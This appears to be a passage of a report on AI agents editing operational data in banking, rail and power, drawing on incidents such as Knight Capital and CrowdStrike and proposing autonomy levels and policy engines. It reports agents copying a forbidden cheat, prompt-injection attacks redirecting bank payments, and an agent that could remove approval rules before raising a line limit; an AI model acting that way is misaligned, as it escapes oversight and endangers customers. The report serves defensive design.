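The bank can release a held payment later, although by then the customer may have missed a rent payment or lost a purchase. A released payment is harder to recover, and once a thief has moved the money on, the bank can refund the victim only from its own funds. For a single payment, a wrong release is usually the worse mistake, but a rule that held every salary on payday would also be an emergency.

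*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), records in detail how fast losses can build up, though in share trading rather than payments. It sets out what went wrong at Knight, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

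Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, needed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no value attached to an order, that had once switched on a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

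In late July a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When orders arrived on 1 August, "yes" started the new programme on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without a working counter, the eighth server kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled.

The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

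Knight had warnings and limits, but none of them could stop the router. Starting about 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

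Staff made things worse when they tried to undo the change by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so Power Peg started on those servers as well. Restoring an earlier version is safe only if everything that interacts with it also matches that version.

The flag is the part of this case most like a knowledge base entry. Its value was correct, but one server read it using an outdated definition. An agent could cause the same mismatch if it changed the meaning of a payment code without knowing every program that reads the code.

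Knight had also had a smaller accident, caused by wrong data, in October 2011. One of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and quoted prices from it on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders.

The 2012 loss is a better guide to how quickly a wrong fraud rule could cause losses than to how large they could be. A fraud rule does not buy shares with the bank's money, so losses could grow only as fast as customers and thieves sent payments. Even so, CommBank processes an average of about 625,000 payments every 45 minutes.

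### Rail: a false confirmation

On a conventional British line, drivers learn about a temporary speed restriction from a weekly notice, from signs beside the track, and from magnets between the rails that trigger a warning in the cab. The Cambrian lines in Wales, which have used in-cab signalling since 2011, have no such signs. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permitted speed. The speed appears on the driver's screen, and on-board equipment enforces it. If a restriction is missing from that computer, the screen shows a higher permitted speed and the equipment lets the train run at it.

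The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traces a signalling failure on 20 October 2017 to a restart of the radio block centre the night before. The centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a precaution when it met a situation its software could not resolve. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits but not the permanent ones, so a separate server had to send the temporary ones again. That night part of the server's program had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, and it sent nothing. The signalling system lost all seven temporary limits on the line, each of which gave people at a level crossing enough time to see a train coming.

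The signalling had to meet a standard of about one dangerous failure in a billion hours, but the designers had built the server to a lower one. To make up the difference, they required a signaller to check the automatic reload by comparing the restrictions on a screen with a printed list before letting trains run.

But the part of the program that should have sent the restrictions also updated the screen. After that part failed, the screen still showed the data from before the restart, with a green flag at every restriction, so a signaller who did the check perfectly would have found nothing wrong. The button for resuming service also became active.

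The next morning, three trains ran over the line without their drivers reporting a problem, although drivers must read the weekly notice and report any restriction missing from the display. RAIB suggests that staff rely on the display so heavily that it may override what they remember from the notice. At about 10:02 a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault. No accident resulted, but the higher speed left people at any crossing less time to get clear. With an illustrative view of 150 metres along the track, they would have 18 seconds at 30 km/h but less than 7 at 80 km/h.

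Normal service resumed at 15:50, almost six hours later. Restarting the computers had not helped, so staff deleted the server's database and typed the restrictions in again. They then sent a test train through slowly while its driver confirmed that the restrictions appeared on the display. In the process, staff lost the records that would have established whether the database was corrupt, so RAIB can only call corruption a probable cause.

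The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), had already fixed this weakness in a similar system on a French high-speed line by moving temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart. The same change would have prevented the failure in Wales, but the supplier did not make it there because it considered the signaller's check sufficient, although that check could not detect this failure.

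After the incident, staff began verifying the restrictions with a data logger connected to the lines between the computers, and confirming daily that the restrictions were reaching trains. RAIB also recommended a technical solution that would not depend on signallers. The rail regulator has since closed that recommendation, according to a letter by Stewart (2024), *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*.

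An agent would repeat the designers' mistake if it edited a restriction and then confirmed the edit by reading the same database. Someone has to check what the trains receive to find out whether the restriction will take effect.

### Power: a model with the wrong lines in service

Grid operators cannot measure everything, so they use a program called a state estimator to calculate the flow on each line from the available readings and a stored record of which lines are in service. A second program, contingency analysis, uses the estimator's result to simulate the loss of particular lines or power stations and lists the overloads that would follow, so that operators can act before anything fails. If the record shows a line in service when it is actually off, the calculated flows disagree with the measured ones, and the estimator may produce no usable result, leaving contingency analysis without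 the input it needs.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how this happened at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability for a region that included FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. MISO considered both programs still under development at the time.

| Time | MISO's model | The grid |
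|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator fails because the record shows a disconnected line in service | |
| 13:00 to 13:07 | An analyst corrects the record and gets good results, but forgets to switch the automatic five-minute runs back on | |
| 13:31 | | A large generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:02 | The record does not change | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and disconnects |
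| 14:40 | Staff switch the automatic runs back on, but the estimator fails again | |
| 15:05 | Still no usable result | FirstEnergy loses its first major line |
| 15:32 | Staff are checking the southern Ohio line's status by phone | FirstEnergy loses a second major line |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis works again | FirstEnergy loses a third major line |
| 16:04 | Both programs are back in full automatic operation | |
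| 16:06 | | FirstEnergy loses the Sammis–Star line, and the cascade begins |

The blackout affected about 50 million people, lasted four days in parts of the United States, and cost the country an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The first lines failed because of overgrown trees, not wrong data. FirstEnergy's three major lines touched the trees while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, the highest flows allowed for a limited time.

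After 15:05, the loss of one more line or power station could have pushed other lines past their emergency limits. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to reduce the flows, but MISO could not warn FirstEnergy of this risk. A separate MISO monitoring tool, which did not depend on the estimator, also went wrong at 15:05 because its model still included the line that FirstEnergy had just lost.

A warning might have been enough to keep the Sammis–Star line in service. Simulations by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force indicate that the line would have stayed in service if operators had cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. By 15:46 they would have had to cut at least 1,500 MW, and it may already have been too late.

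It is less clear that FirstEnergy would have acted. Its alarm software had failed at 14:14, and its operators did not know. When a neighbouring utility, AEP, called to ask about a shared line that had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator saw no alarm and did not pursue the matter. It was 15:42 before an operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

### Line A when line B fails

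MISO's staff could at least see that something was wrong, because the estimator failed. A wrong limit does not make the estimator fail, because the estimator calculates flows without using the limit.

Suppose that line A carries 300 MW and line B carries 240 MW. If B fails, 60% of its flow moves to A and the rest takes other routes. Contingency analysis calculates:

flow on A after B fails = 300 + (0.60 × 240) = 300 + 144 = 444 MW

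This exceeds the true limit of 400 MW by 44 MW, or 11%, but it is 16 MW below the false limit of 460 MW, so the program reports no problem. With the correct limit, operators would have reduced the flow on A to 256 MW in advance (400 − 144), assuming the flow on B stayed the same. The false limit would let them raise the flow on A to 316 MW.

Nothing looks wrong until B fails, because 300 MW is safe under either limit. A's conductors then heat up, expand and sag towards whatever is below them. Many lines have a higher emergency rating that gives operators some time to respond. But on three of the four 345,000-volt lines that failed in Ohio before the cascade, FirstEnergy had set the emergency rating equal to the normal one, so the single limit in this example is plausible.

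Relays operate without using the stored limit, so a wrong entry in the knowledge base cannot affect them. They respond to electrical conditions on the line itself and disconnect it when they detect a short circuit, such as one caused by contact with a tree. However, they protect equipment rather than customers' supply. If a relay disconnects line A, another 444 MW has to flow through other lines.

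When FirstEnergy's second line in Ohio failed, the estimated flow on the third rose from 82% to 120% of its normal rating, and the third line failed about ten minutes later. During the cascade, relays disconnected lines and power stations to protect them from damage, and the blackout spread.

A limit can also be too high even if it was entered correctly. FirstEnergy assumed a cooling wind of 1.9 metres per second when it calculated emergency ratings for many of its lines, but in parts of the Akron area that afternoon the wind was no more than 0.6 metres per second. An agent that copied such a rating correctly would still have stored a number too high for the weather.

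### CrowdStrike: one update in many companies

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from one supplier, CrowdStrike, stopped computers in many companies at once. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, security software that watches customers' computers for attacks. Besides new versions of the software, it sends out content updates containing patterns for recognising new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that this content is configuration data, not code. Of the data involved in the four cases, this content is the most like a bank's fraud rules.

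The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a template for patterns with 21 fields. The software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. At first, every pattern accepted anything in field 21, so the software never looked for the missing value. On 19 July, a new pattern specified what field 21 should contain. The software looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list and crashed. Because it runs in the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer.

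CrowdStrike's automatic validator passed the new pattern because it compared the pattern with the template's definition, which also listed 21 fields. Unlike the check in Wales, which failed because it ran on the same faulty program as the reload, CrowdStrike's validator ran separately, but it relied on the same wrong field count as the pattern. Testing the new pattern on a computer running the actual software could have exposed the mismatch.

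CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the pattern because it trusted a stress test from March, its validator, and the record of earlier patterns, which had caused no trouble. None of those earlier patterns had made the software read field 21, so their success did not show that the new one was safe.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its software first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates skipped these stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. A company could easily make the same distinction for its agents, strictly reviewing their changes to code but letting them freely change anything it regards as only data. CrowdStrike has since started releasing content gradually and given customers more control over when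 they receive it.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the broad impact to the kind of businesses that use CrowdStrike. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* lists airlines, banks, media and healthcare among the disrupted sectors. It does not mention railways or power companies, so of the three sectors in this report, it is direct evidence only for banking.

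Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for fixing them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the failure, the number of Windows computers connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before the update, within the normal weekly variation.

### When an agent makes the edit

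An agent with write permission could store a wrong threshold, speed restriction or line status, and it might do so more often than a person because it makes more edits. Knight's loss followed from one missed server in one installation. An agent that updates hundreds of entries a day would have to make far fewer mistakes per edit than a technician to avoid causing more failures overall.

Agents could also help by reading warnings that people overlook. At Knight, nobody acted on the 97 emails. At MISO, operators missed alarms from FirstEnergy's network, partly because they had to look up which line each alarm concerned. An agent could read every message and do every look-up within minutes.

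An agent might still trust the wrong source. The FirstEnergy operator trusted the absence of alarms over a neighbour's phone call. In Vaid's programming experiments, most agents ignored a teammate's warning once a cheat was marked as accepted in the shared record. Operators should therefore test what an agent does when the knowledge base conflicts with a phone call or a measurement.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that an AI failure could spread widely because many services depend on electricity and telecommunications. They base this on the theory of accidents in tightly connected systems, not on a recorded disruption. CrowdStrike's update spread differently, through a common supplier. Banks, railways and power companies that used the same supplier's agents or the same library of procedures would run a similar risk. A wrong entry in a shared library could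 reach all of them before anyone reported a problem.

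## Limiting what an agent may change by itself

A company can prevent some of these failures by deciding in advance which entries an agent may change by itself and enforcing that decision with software the agent cannot alter. Each kind of entry needs its own limit, because a limit strict enough for line ratings would be too strict for incident logs.

### Four autonomy levels

An autonomy level is how far an agent may go without a person. At the lowest level, read, the agent retrieves entries and answers questions about them. At the second, propose, it drafts a change and a person enters it. At the third, apply after approval, the agent makes the change itself once a person has agreed. At the highest, apply alone, the agent makes the change without approval, and people review it later, if at all.

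An agent can propose changes for a person to review, or apply changes itself after a person approves them. An agent that only proposes has no password or tool for writing to the knowledge base, so it cannot change an entry even if it malfunctions or an attacker takes it over. An agent that applies approved changes has that access, so something else must stop it from skipping the approval.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, define each level as a contract with five parts:

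C(k) = (T(k), R(k), G(k), U(k), B(k))

For level k, T is the set of tools the agent may use, R is the evidence it must collect before acting, and G is the set of checks it cannot bypass. U specifies how it must roll out, undo and record a change, and B sets budgets for cost, time and risk. If the contract for line ratings had required a signed rating sheet naming line A, the agent could not have acted on a repair note about line B. Bilal and colleagues offer the contract as a design template and have not tested it.

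### Choosing a level for each entry

How much an agent may change by itself should depend on how much harm a wrong entry could do, whether anyone could reverse that harm, and how long the error would stay hidden. Correcting the entry may not reverse the harm. A bank can easily correct a fraud threshold, for example, but may never recover the money stolen in the meantime.

A simple rule is to let an agent apply a change by itself only if an error would do minor, reversible harm and someone would notice it within hours. If an error could injure people or cut off electricity, the agent should only propose the change. Changes between these extremes need approval. The table applies this rule to six invented entries. An operator with better ways of detecting errors could reasonably choose differently.

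| Entry | Likely harm from an error | Can people reverse the harm? | Time to notice | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank: report that a card is stolen | An honest customer cannot pay | Mostly, by unblocking the card | Hours | Apply alone |
| Bank: $5,000 threshold for holding first payments | Thieves receive large payments | Often not | Days or weeks | Apply after approval |
| Rail: fault log written from a radio call | A wrong diagnosis and a longer delay | Yes, if the dispatcher corrects the log before acting | Minutes, if the dispatcher reads it | Apply alone, marked "unconfirmed" |
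| Rail: 30 km/h limit at a level crossing | Death or injury | No | Hours or longer | Propose |
| Power: date when line B returns from repair | A schedule that relies on a missing line | Yes, before that day | Days | Apply after approval |
| Power: line A's limit of 400 MW | Loss of supply after line B fails | No | Possibly not until line B fails | Propose |

An agent's limits can also depend on the direction of a change. A bank could let its agent block cards by itself but require a person to unblock them, because giving a thief access to an account is a worse mistake than inconveniencing a customer. Lowering line A's limit or adding a speed restriction is also usually safer than raising the limit or removing the restriction.

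Bilal and colleagues also suggest scoring each individual change:

risk = α × blast + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Blast is how much the change could affect, novelty is how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and coverage is how thoroughly tests exercise what the change affects. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ, and software blocks any change whose score exceeds the threshold for the agent's level.

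Adding these terms together can let a good score on one hide a bad score on another. CrowdStrike's faulty pattern resembled earlier harmless ones and had passed a validator, so it might have scored well on novelty and coverage even though it went to every customer at once. It would be safer to use the score only to lower an agent's authority below the level set for that kind of entry.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

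The easiest way to restrict an agent is to add a sentence to its instructions, such as "never raise a line's limit without an engineer's approval". The model reads this along with the repair notes and everything else in its prompt, and it makes a forbidden edit less likely, but the database will still accept one if the model requests it. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, most of the agents copied a cheat that their instructions forbade. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies and recommends enforcing a rule in software wherever someone can define it precisely.

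Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how much it helps to enforce an agent's policy from outside the agent. They used a benchmark in which an agent follows a written policy while serving simulated customers of an airline and a shop. With the policy only in the prompt, 66.3% of the agent's attempts to change airline records broke it. With a separate program checking each attempt, violations fell to 2.6%. In the shop, they fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline improvement was 26-fold under a strict reading of the rule about asking customers to confirm changes, and 14-fold under a more lenient one.

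The checking program is a policy engine, meaning software outside the model that compares each requested action with a set of rules. In NOMOS, a language model reads the written policy once and drafts the rules, and ordinary code tests the drafts for faults. After that, the engine runs without a model and makes each decision in microseconds. It uses only what tools have returned and what the user has said, not the agent's own claims. An agent couldn't get the 460 MW figure accepted just by asserting that an engineer had approved it.

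Code had to repair or reject 37% of the drafted airline rules and 13% of the drafted shop rules because of structural faults. One draft blocked every tool, including the tools for verifying identity, until the agent had verified the customer's identity. Another rule, written during development, looked sound but blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in tasks that the agent had completed correctly. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old transcripts. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes of its own policy engine that rules that always give the same answer to the same input can still be wrong or incomplete.

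In a test with simulated bank accounts, attackers hid instructions in text the agent would read, and 46.5% of the attacks succeeded without the engine. With the engine, none of 288 attacks succeeded, because one rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. In eight cases the agent still sent an attacker's payment to a familiar recipient, which the rule permitted. The rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only on the bill. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with the engine and 79.2% without it, though 16 tasks are too few to establish a real difference.

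Checking each action separately misses problems that arise from the order of actions. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that keeps track of earlier actions, so it could, for example, require an agent to open line A's rating sheet before proposing a new rating. The engine generates its rules from the user's request. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, another system that does this, on the same banking tasks. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time, mostly on requests that did not name a recipient, such as "pay the bill, like last month". Rules drawn from company policy therefore seem better suited to protecting a knowledge base, because they stay the same however someone words a request.

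### Permissions, separate stores and caps

An agent can be allowed to make some kinds of change but not others. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) proposes separate controls over who may create, approve, edit, delete, expire, condense or share each stored item. For example, a railway could let an agent add speed restrictions but not delete them. These controls work only if the store records each entry's type and who has authority over it. Ding and colleagues warn that if an agent saves a value without recording its authority, no later step can govern that value.

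Permissions can also conflict. Suppose an administrator gives an agent access to all equipment records for a weekend project, forgetting that these include line ratings. *Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents. The software applies hard safety checks before any ordinary permission, and it allows each request, denies it or asks a person. A hard check on line ratings would still deny the agent's edits to them, despite the administrator's permission.

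Hard limits are safest in a separate store that the agent's credentials cannot open. A grid operator could keep a transmission line's 400 MW ceiling there and its working limit in the ordinary knowledge base. The agent could lower the working limit on a hot day and restore it afterwards, but software would reject an attempt to raise it to 460 MW. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check, not yet tested, that rejects updates contradicting a protected set of core facts. A ceiling check cannot detect a wrong value below the ceiling. If heat had reduced the line's safe flow to 370 MW, a working limit of 390 MW would still pass.

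Caps restrict how much an agent can change at once. A cap of 5% per edit would block a 15% increase from 400 to 460 MW. But an agent could still raise the value from 400 to 420, then 441, then 463 MW, without exceeding 5% in any edit. The cap should therefore apply to the total change since a person last approved the value.

A company can also cap how often an agent acts and how much it affects at one time. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes an agent system for a large cloud network with both caps. Before each action, the system estimates which services and customers a failure would affect, and it passes the action to a person if the estimated impact is too high. Such caps work only if software enforces them, and no software enforced Knight's $2 million limit.

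### Protection that does not depend on the agent

Engineers faced a similar problem before language models existed, because some control software is too complex to prove safe. One solution is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides into three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the equipment but is not guaranteed to be safe. A monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers trust if the equipment gets close to an unsafe state.

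*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs for sorting a list. The fast one is too complex to verify, while the slow one is proven correct. A small program checks whether the fast one has put the items in order without adding, losing or altering any. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct, whatever errors the fast program makes.

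With physical equipment, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha proposes checking instead whether the command would leave the equipment in a condition from which the simple controller could keep it stable. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its main flight-control software is new and complex, and its backup uses control laws from the older 747. The main software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range the backup can handle. In the terms of *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this separates a controller's capability from its authority.

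According to Sha, the simple part must act in time, work correctly despite the faults it is meant to handle, and be safe from corruption by faults in the complex part. An agent that edits a knowledge base can easily break the last condition, because the simple part may read its limits from the entries the agent edits.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) calculates how each action an agent proposes would change the flows on a power grid, and blocks the action if it would overload a line, isolate part of the network or break another limit. In 500 simulated attacks, a random generator standing in for the agent proposed 421 unsafe actions. A check that each command had the right format stopped none of them, a filter for suspicious wording let 210 through, and TwinGridShield stopped them all. But Rafy judged safety with the same model and line ratings that TwinGridShield used, so the perfect score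 shows only that the program applied its own rules correctly.

Rafy then made the lines' true ratings lower than the stored ones:

| True ratings compared with stored ratings | Unsafe actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0% |
| 5% lower | 10.24% |
| 10% lower | 16.85% |
| 20% lower | 30.09% |

Line A's true limit of 400 MW is 13% below the false entry of 460 MW. Rafy changed every line's rating at once, on a small test network with invented ratings, so the percentages do not apply directly to Line A. They do show that a sound checker can fail when an agent has already corrupted the checker's data. Rafy suggests leaving a margin below each stored rating, although this would block more safe actions.

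Relays on power lines avoid this problem because they respond to conditions on the line itself. Railways also have automatic protection, which can intervene when a driver exceeds the permitted speed or distance, or an operator tries to set conflicting routes (Milburn and Erskine, 2019). On the Cambrian lines, though, the equipment that enforced speed limits took temporary limits from the database that failed. Driverless railways such as London's Docklands Light Railway have good safety records, which *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) attributes partly to barriers around the track and a signalling system that controls train movements. Those records support automation within fixed protection, but they are little evidence on whether an agent can safely edit the data that the protection uses. A bank's payment system could similarly enforce a maximum daily total that the fraud agent cannot change.

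The nearest equivalent of the simple controller for a knowledge base is to keep the last approved value whenever a new one fails a check. But a monitor that can compare 460 MW with a ceiling may not be able to determine whether a repair note is about line A. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a Simplex-like check on agents' changes to cloud systems, but accepts that assurance against such errors of meaning remains probabilistic. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt these safety methods to agents whose failures come from faulty reasoning.

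### Who may edit the rules

Rules about editing are themselves stored somewhere, so an agent might be able to edit them. This possibility is easy to see in Governed Evolving Memory, a model of agent memory that Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, define as:

M(t) = (D(t), S(t), P(t))

The state of the memory at any time consists of its content, its structure, and its policies on access and change. The content includes facts such as line A's limit of 400 MW. The structure includes links between entries, such as one showing that the limit for the whole route depends on line A's. Each policy specifies an event, a condition and an action. For example, when a line's limit changes and other entries depend on it, the software marks those entries for review. Before saving a change, the software checks the proposed new state against the policies and rejects the change if it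 breaks one.

Orogat and Mansour built a prototype, MemState, to show that ordinary database software can support this. MemState keeps old values and their sources when new ones arrive, so it would preserve the 400 MW value. It also treats reading as a kind of change, because entries that are retrieved frequently become more prominent and harder to archive. Even an agent with read-only access would therefore affect what others see.

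Because the policies are part of the memory's state, someone can add or replace them without rewriting the program. Orogat and Mansour do not specify who can do this. If an agent may edit the policies, it can remove the rule that ratings need an engineer's approval, then raise line A's limit without breaking any of the remaining rules. A reviewer watching for unusual ratings would not notice the rule's removal, because no rating has changed at that point.

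The policies should therefore be stored with the hard limits, where an agent can propose changes but not make them. The same applies to any document from which software generates rules. In a system like NOMOS, an agent that could reword the written policy could change the policy engine the next time someone ran the compiler. The chain of permissions has to end with named people whose authority does not come from the knowledge base.

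### Promoting and demoting agents by their record

Instead of fixing an agent's level permanently, a company could let the agent earn more authority. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, describes a system that does this for faults in a cloud network serving millions of customers. Its agents diagnose a fault, plan a repair, carry it out and check the result. They have five levels:

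| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest an action for a person to carry out |
| 1 | Act after a person approves |
| 2 | Act alone, with a person reviewing afterwards |
| 3 | Act without a person on approved kinds of fault |
| 4 | Revise its own operating procedures in light of results |

An agent must meet performance targets for a minimum period before it can move up a level. The targets cover successful repairs, speed, unnecessary actions, reversed actions and how often people overrule it. If the agent fails too often on one kind of fault, the system automatically demotes it for that kind. If failures rise across the board, the whole system can return to giving advice. At Level 4, an agent rewrites the knowledge base that guides its later work, so this level needs the strictest control over who approves the new procedures.

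Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood faults without human involvement, in minutes instead of hours. It took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which affected customers, and had no critical incidents. But Malik does not say how many faults there were, so readers cannot tell how much evidence the lack of critical incidents provides. Malik also omits the targets for promotion and does not report results for level 4 separately.

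Bilal and colleagues found little additional independent evidence when they examined 13 agent systems for network and cloud operations in work published up to August 2026. Eight systems only read and diagnosed, and five could propose changes or carry out limited ones. None had been tested on the full sequence of proposal, independent checking, execution and rollback.

A cloud network resembles a power grid in that traffic from a failed link moves to other links and may overload them, and operators can use software to check a change before making it. The differences matter more for promotion. Malik's system checks that spare equipment can take over before it removes a device from service. It also permits only actions that it can undo, but a railway operator cannot undo a collision the way a computer can resend lost data.

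Faults in a large cloud network are also frequent, so an agent builds up a record quickly. If an agent makes n independent changes with no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 1% after 300 error-free changes and 0.1% after 3,000. A railway that changed five speed restrictions a week would need more than 11 years to make 3,000 changes.

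Even then, the calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every error. A false limit on line A might go unnoticed until line B failed, and would count as a success in the meantime. The record also covers only a particular model with particular tools, so if the company replaces the model, it has reason to start the count again.

### How many wrong entries are live at once

A company can estimate its exposure by multiplying four numbers:

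wrong entries live at one time = changes per day × error rate × share missed × days to detection

The share missed is the fraction of wrong changes that get past the checks and take effect. Suppose agents propose 200 changes a day, 1% are wrong, checks miss 10% of those, and staff take three days on average to find and correct each one:

200 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 3 = 0.6

If detection takes 30 days, the figure is 6. Without checks before changes take effect, the share missed would be 100%, the earlier figure would rise to 6, and the 30-day figure would rise to 60.

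These inputs are invented, and the result is a long-run average that holds only if the rates stay steady and staff correct each error as soon as they detect it. If errors also occur independently, at least one wrong entry is live about 45% of the time when the average is 0.6, and almost always when it is 6. Vaid's agents copied one another's behaviour, so errors may arrive in clusters, making some days much worse than the average. The calculation leaves out derived entries and gives the same weight to a misspelt log entry as to a false line limit.

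It is therefore better to work out the sum separately for each kind of entry. Suppose 190 of the 200 daily changes are log entries whose errors staff find in half a day, and ten are line ratings whose errors take 60 days to find. If both kinds have the same error rate and the same checks, the logs contribute about 0.1 wrong entries and the ratings 0.6, so the ratings account for 86% of the exposure although they are only 5% of the changes.

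### When limits slow urgent corrections

Tight limits can defeat the purpose of using an agent. If an agent proposes 200 changes a day and a person needs five minutes to review each one, approvals take almost 17 hours of staff time a day. Delay can also cause harm, since a new kind of fraud may spread while a rule to stop it waits for approval. A similar worry led CrowdStrike to exempt its content updates from staged release.

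Requiring approval only for the entries that need it removes most of the review work. In the example, reviewing only the ten line ratings would take 50 minutes. Agents can also be useful without permission to edit, as California ISO's agents are.

For emergencies, an operator can let an agent make temporary changes in the safer direction. If an agent finds signs that a speed restriction is missing, it could impose a 30 km/h limit for two hours while a person investigates. If it finds signs that line A's new limit is wrong, it could return the limit to 400 MW. These changes also need caps, because an agent that wrongly slowed every train or held every payment would cause another emergency.

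Allowing an agent to tighten limits but not loosen them by itself doesn't help when the urgent correction is to loosen one. If a faulty fraud rule is holding salaries on payday, customers need the bank to release the payments, but some of those payments may be fraudulent. A person with the authority to decide has to be on duty, and customers will have to wait for that decision.

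## Testing and approving a change before it takes effect

Someone has to check that a change is correct before anyone approves it. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) sets out seven steps for changing the knowledge an AI system uses: propose, validate, simulate, approve, apply, anchor and monitor. Validation, simulation and approval are gates that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect.

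Kang and colleagues illustrate the steps with an imagined hospital. A clinician proposes adding a new biomarker to the rule for diagnosing a rare disease. Specialists check the proposal against existing laboratory rules, software tests it on five years of past patients, and reviewers approve it. The hospital then watches for a jump in alerts and returns to the old rule if one appears. The sequence is sensible but unproven, because Kang and colleagues report no trial of it.

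### From proposal to monitoring

The table follows the proposal to raise line A's limit from 400 to 460 MW.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The repair note and the current limit | A request with the new value, the reason and the source | The note may concern another line |
| Validate | The request, and rules on format, range and evidence | A well-formed request or a rejection | A plausible number for the wrong equipment |
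| Simulate | The request and a model of the grid | A list of overloads and side effects | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Approve | The request, its evidence and the test results | A named person's decision | Whatever the screen omits or the reviewer skips |
| Apply | The approved request | A new version of the entry, at first in a small part of the service if possible | Harm that is rare or slow to appear |
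| Anchor | The new version, its evidence and its approval | A fixed record for later changes and audits | Whether the value is true |
| Monitor | Measurements, alarms and complaints | A decision to keep, pause or reverse the change | Errors that do no harm until conditions change |

If the agent attaches the passage it relied on to its proposed change, ordinary code can check that both name the same equipment. For example, the code would block an edit to line A based on a crew's note about "line B" before anyone ran a simulation. If the note said only "the line", someone would have to ask the crew which line they meant.

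An approval should also cover only the change the reviewer saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to the exact details on the screen, so the agent cannot alter them afterwards. The knowledge base may change while a request is waiting. If a reviewer approves raising line A's limit from 400 to 460 MW, but an engineer lowers the limit to 380 MW in the meantime, the approval no longer describes the edit, and software should send the edit back.

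### Replaying payments against a fraud rule

A bank can run a proposed fraud rule over past transactions and count how many it would have held. In an invented example, an agent proposes lowering the threshold for holding first payments from $5,000 to $2,000. The bank tries both thresholds on a million past first payments, of which 1,000 turned out to be fraudulent.

| Threshold | Fraudulent payments held | Honest payments held |
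|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 400 | 3,000 |
| $2,000 | 600 | 9,000 |

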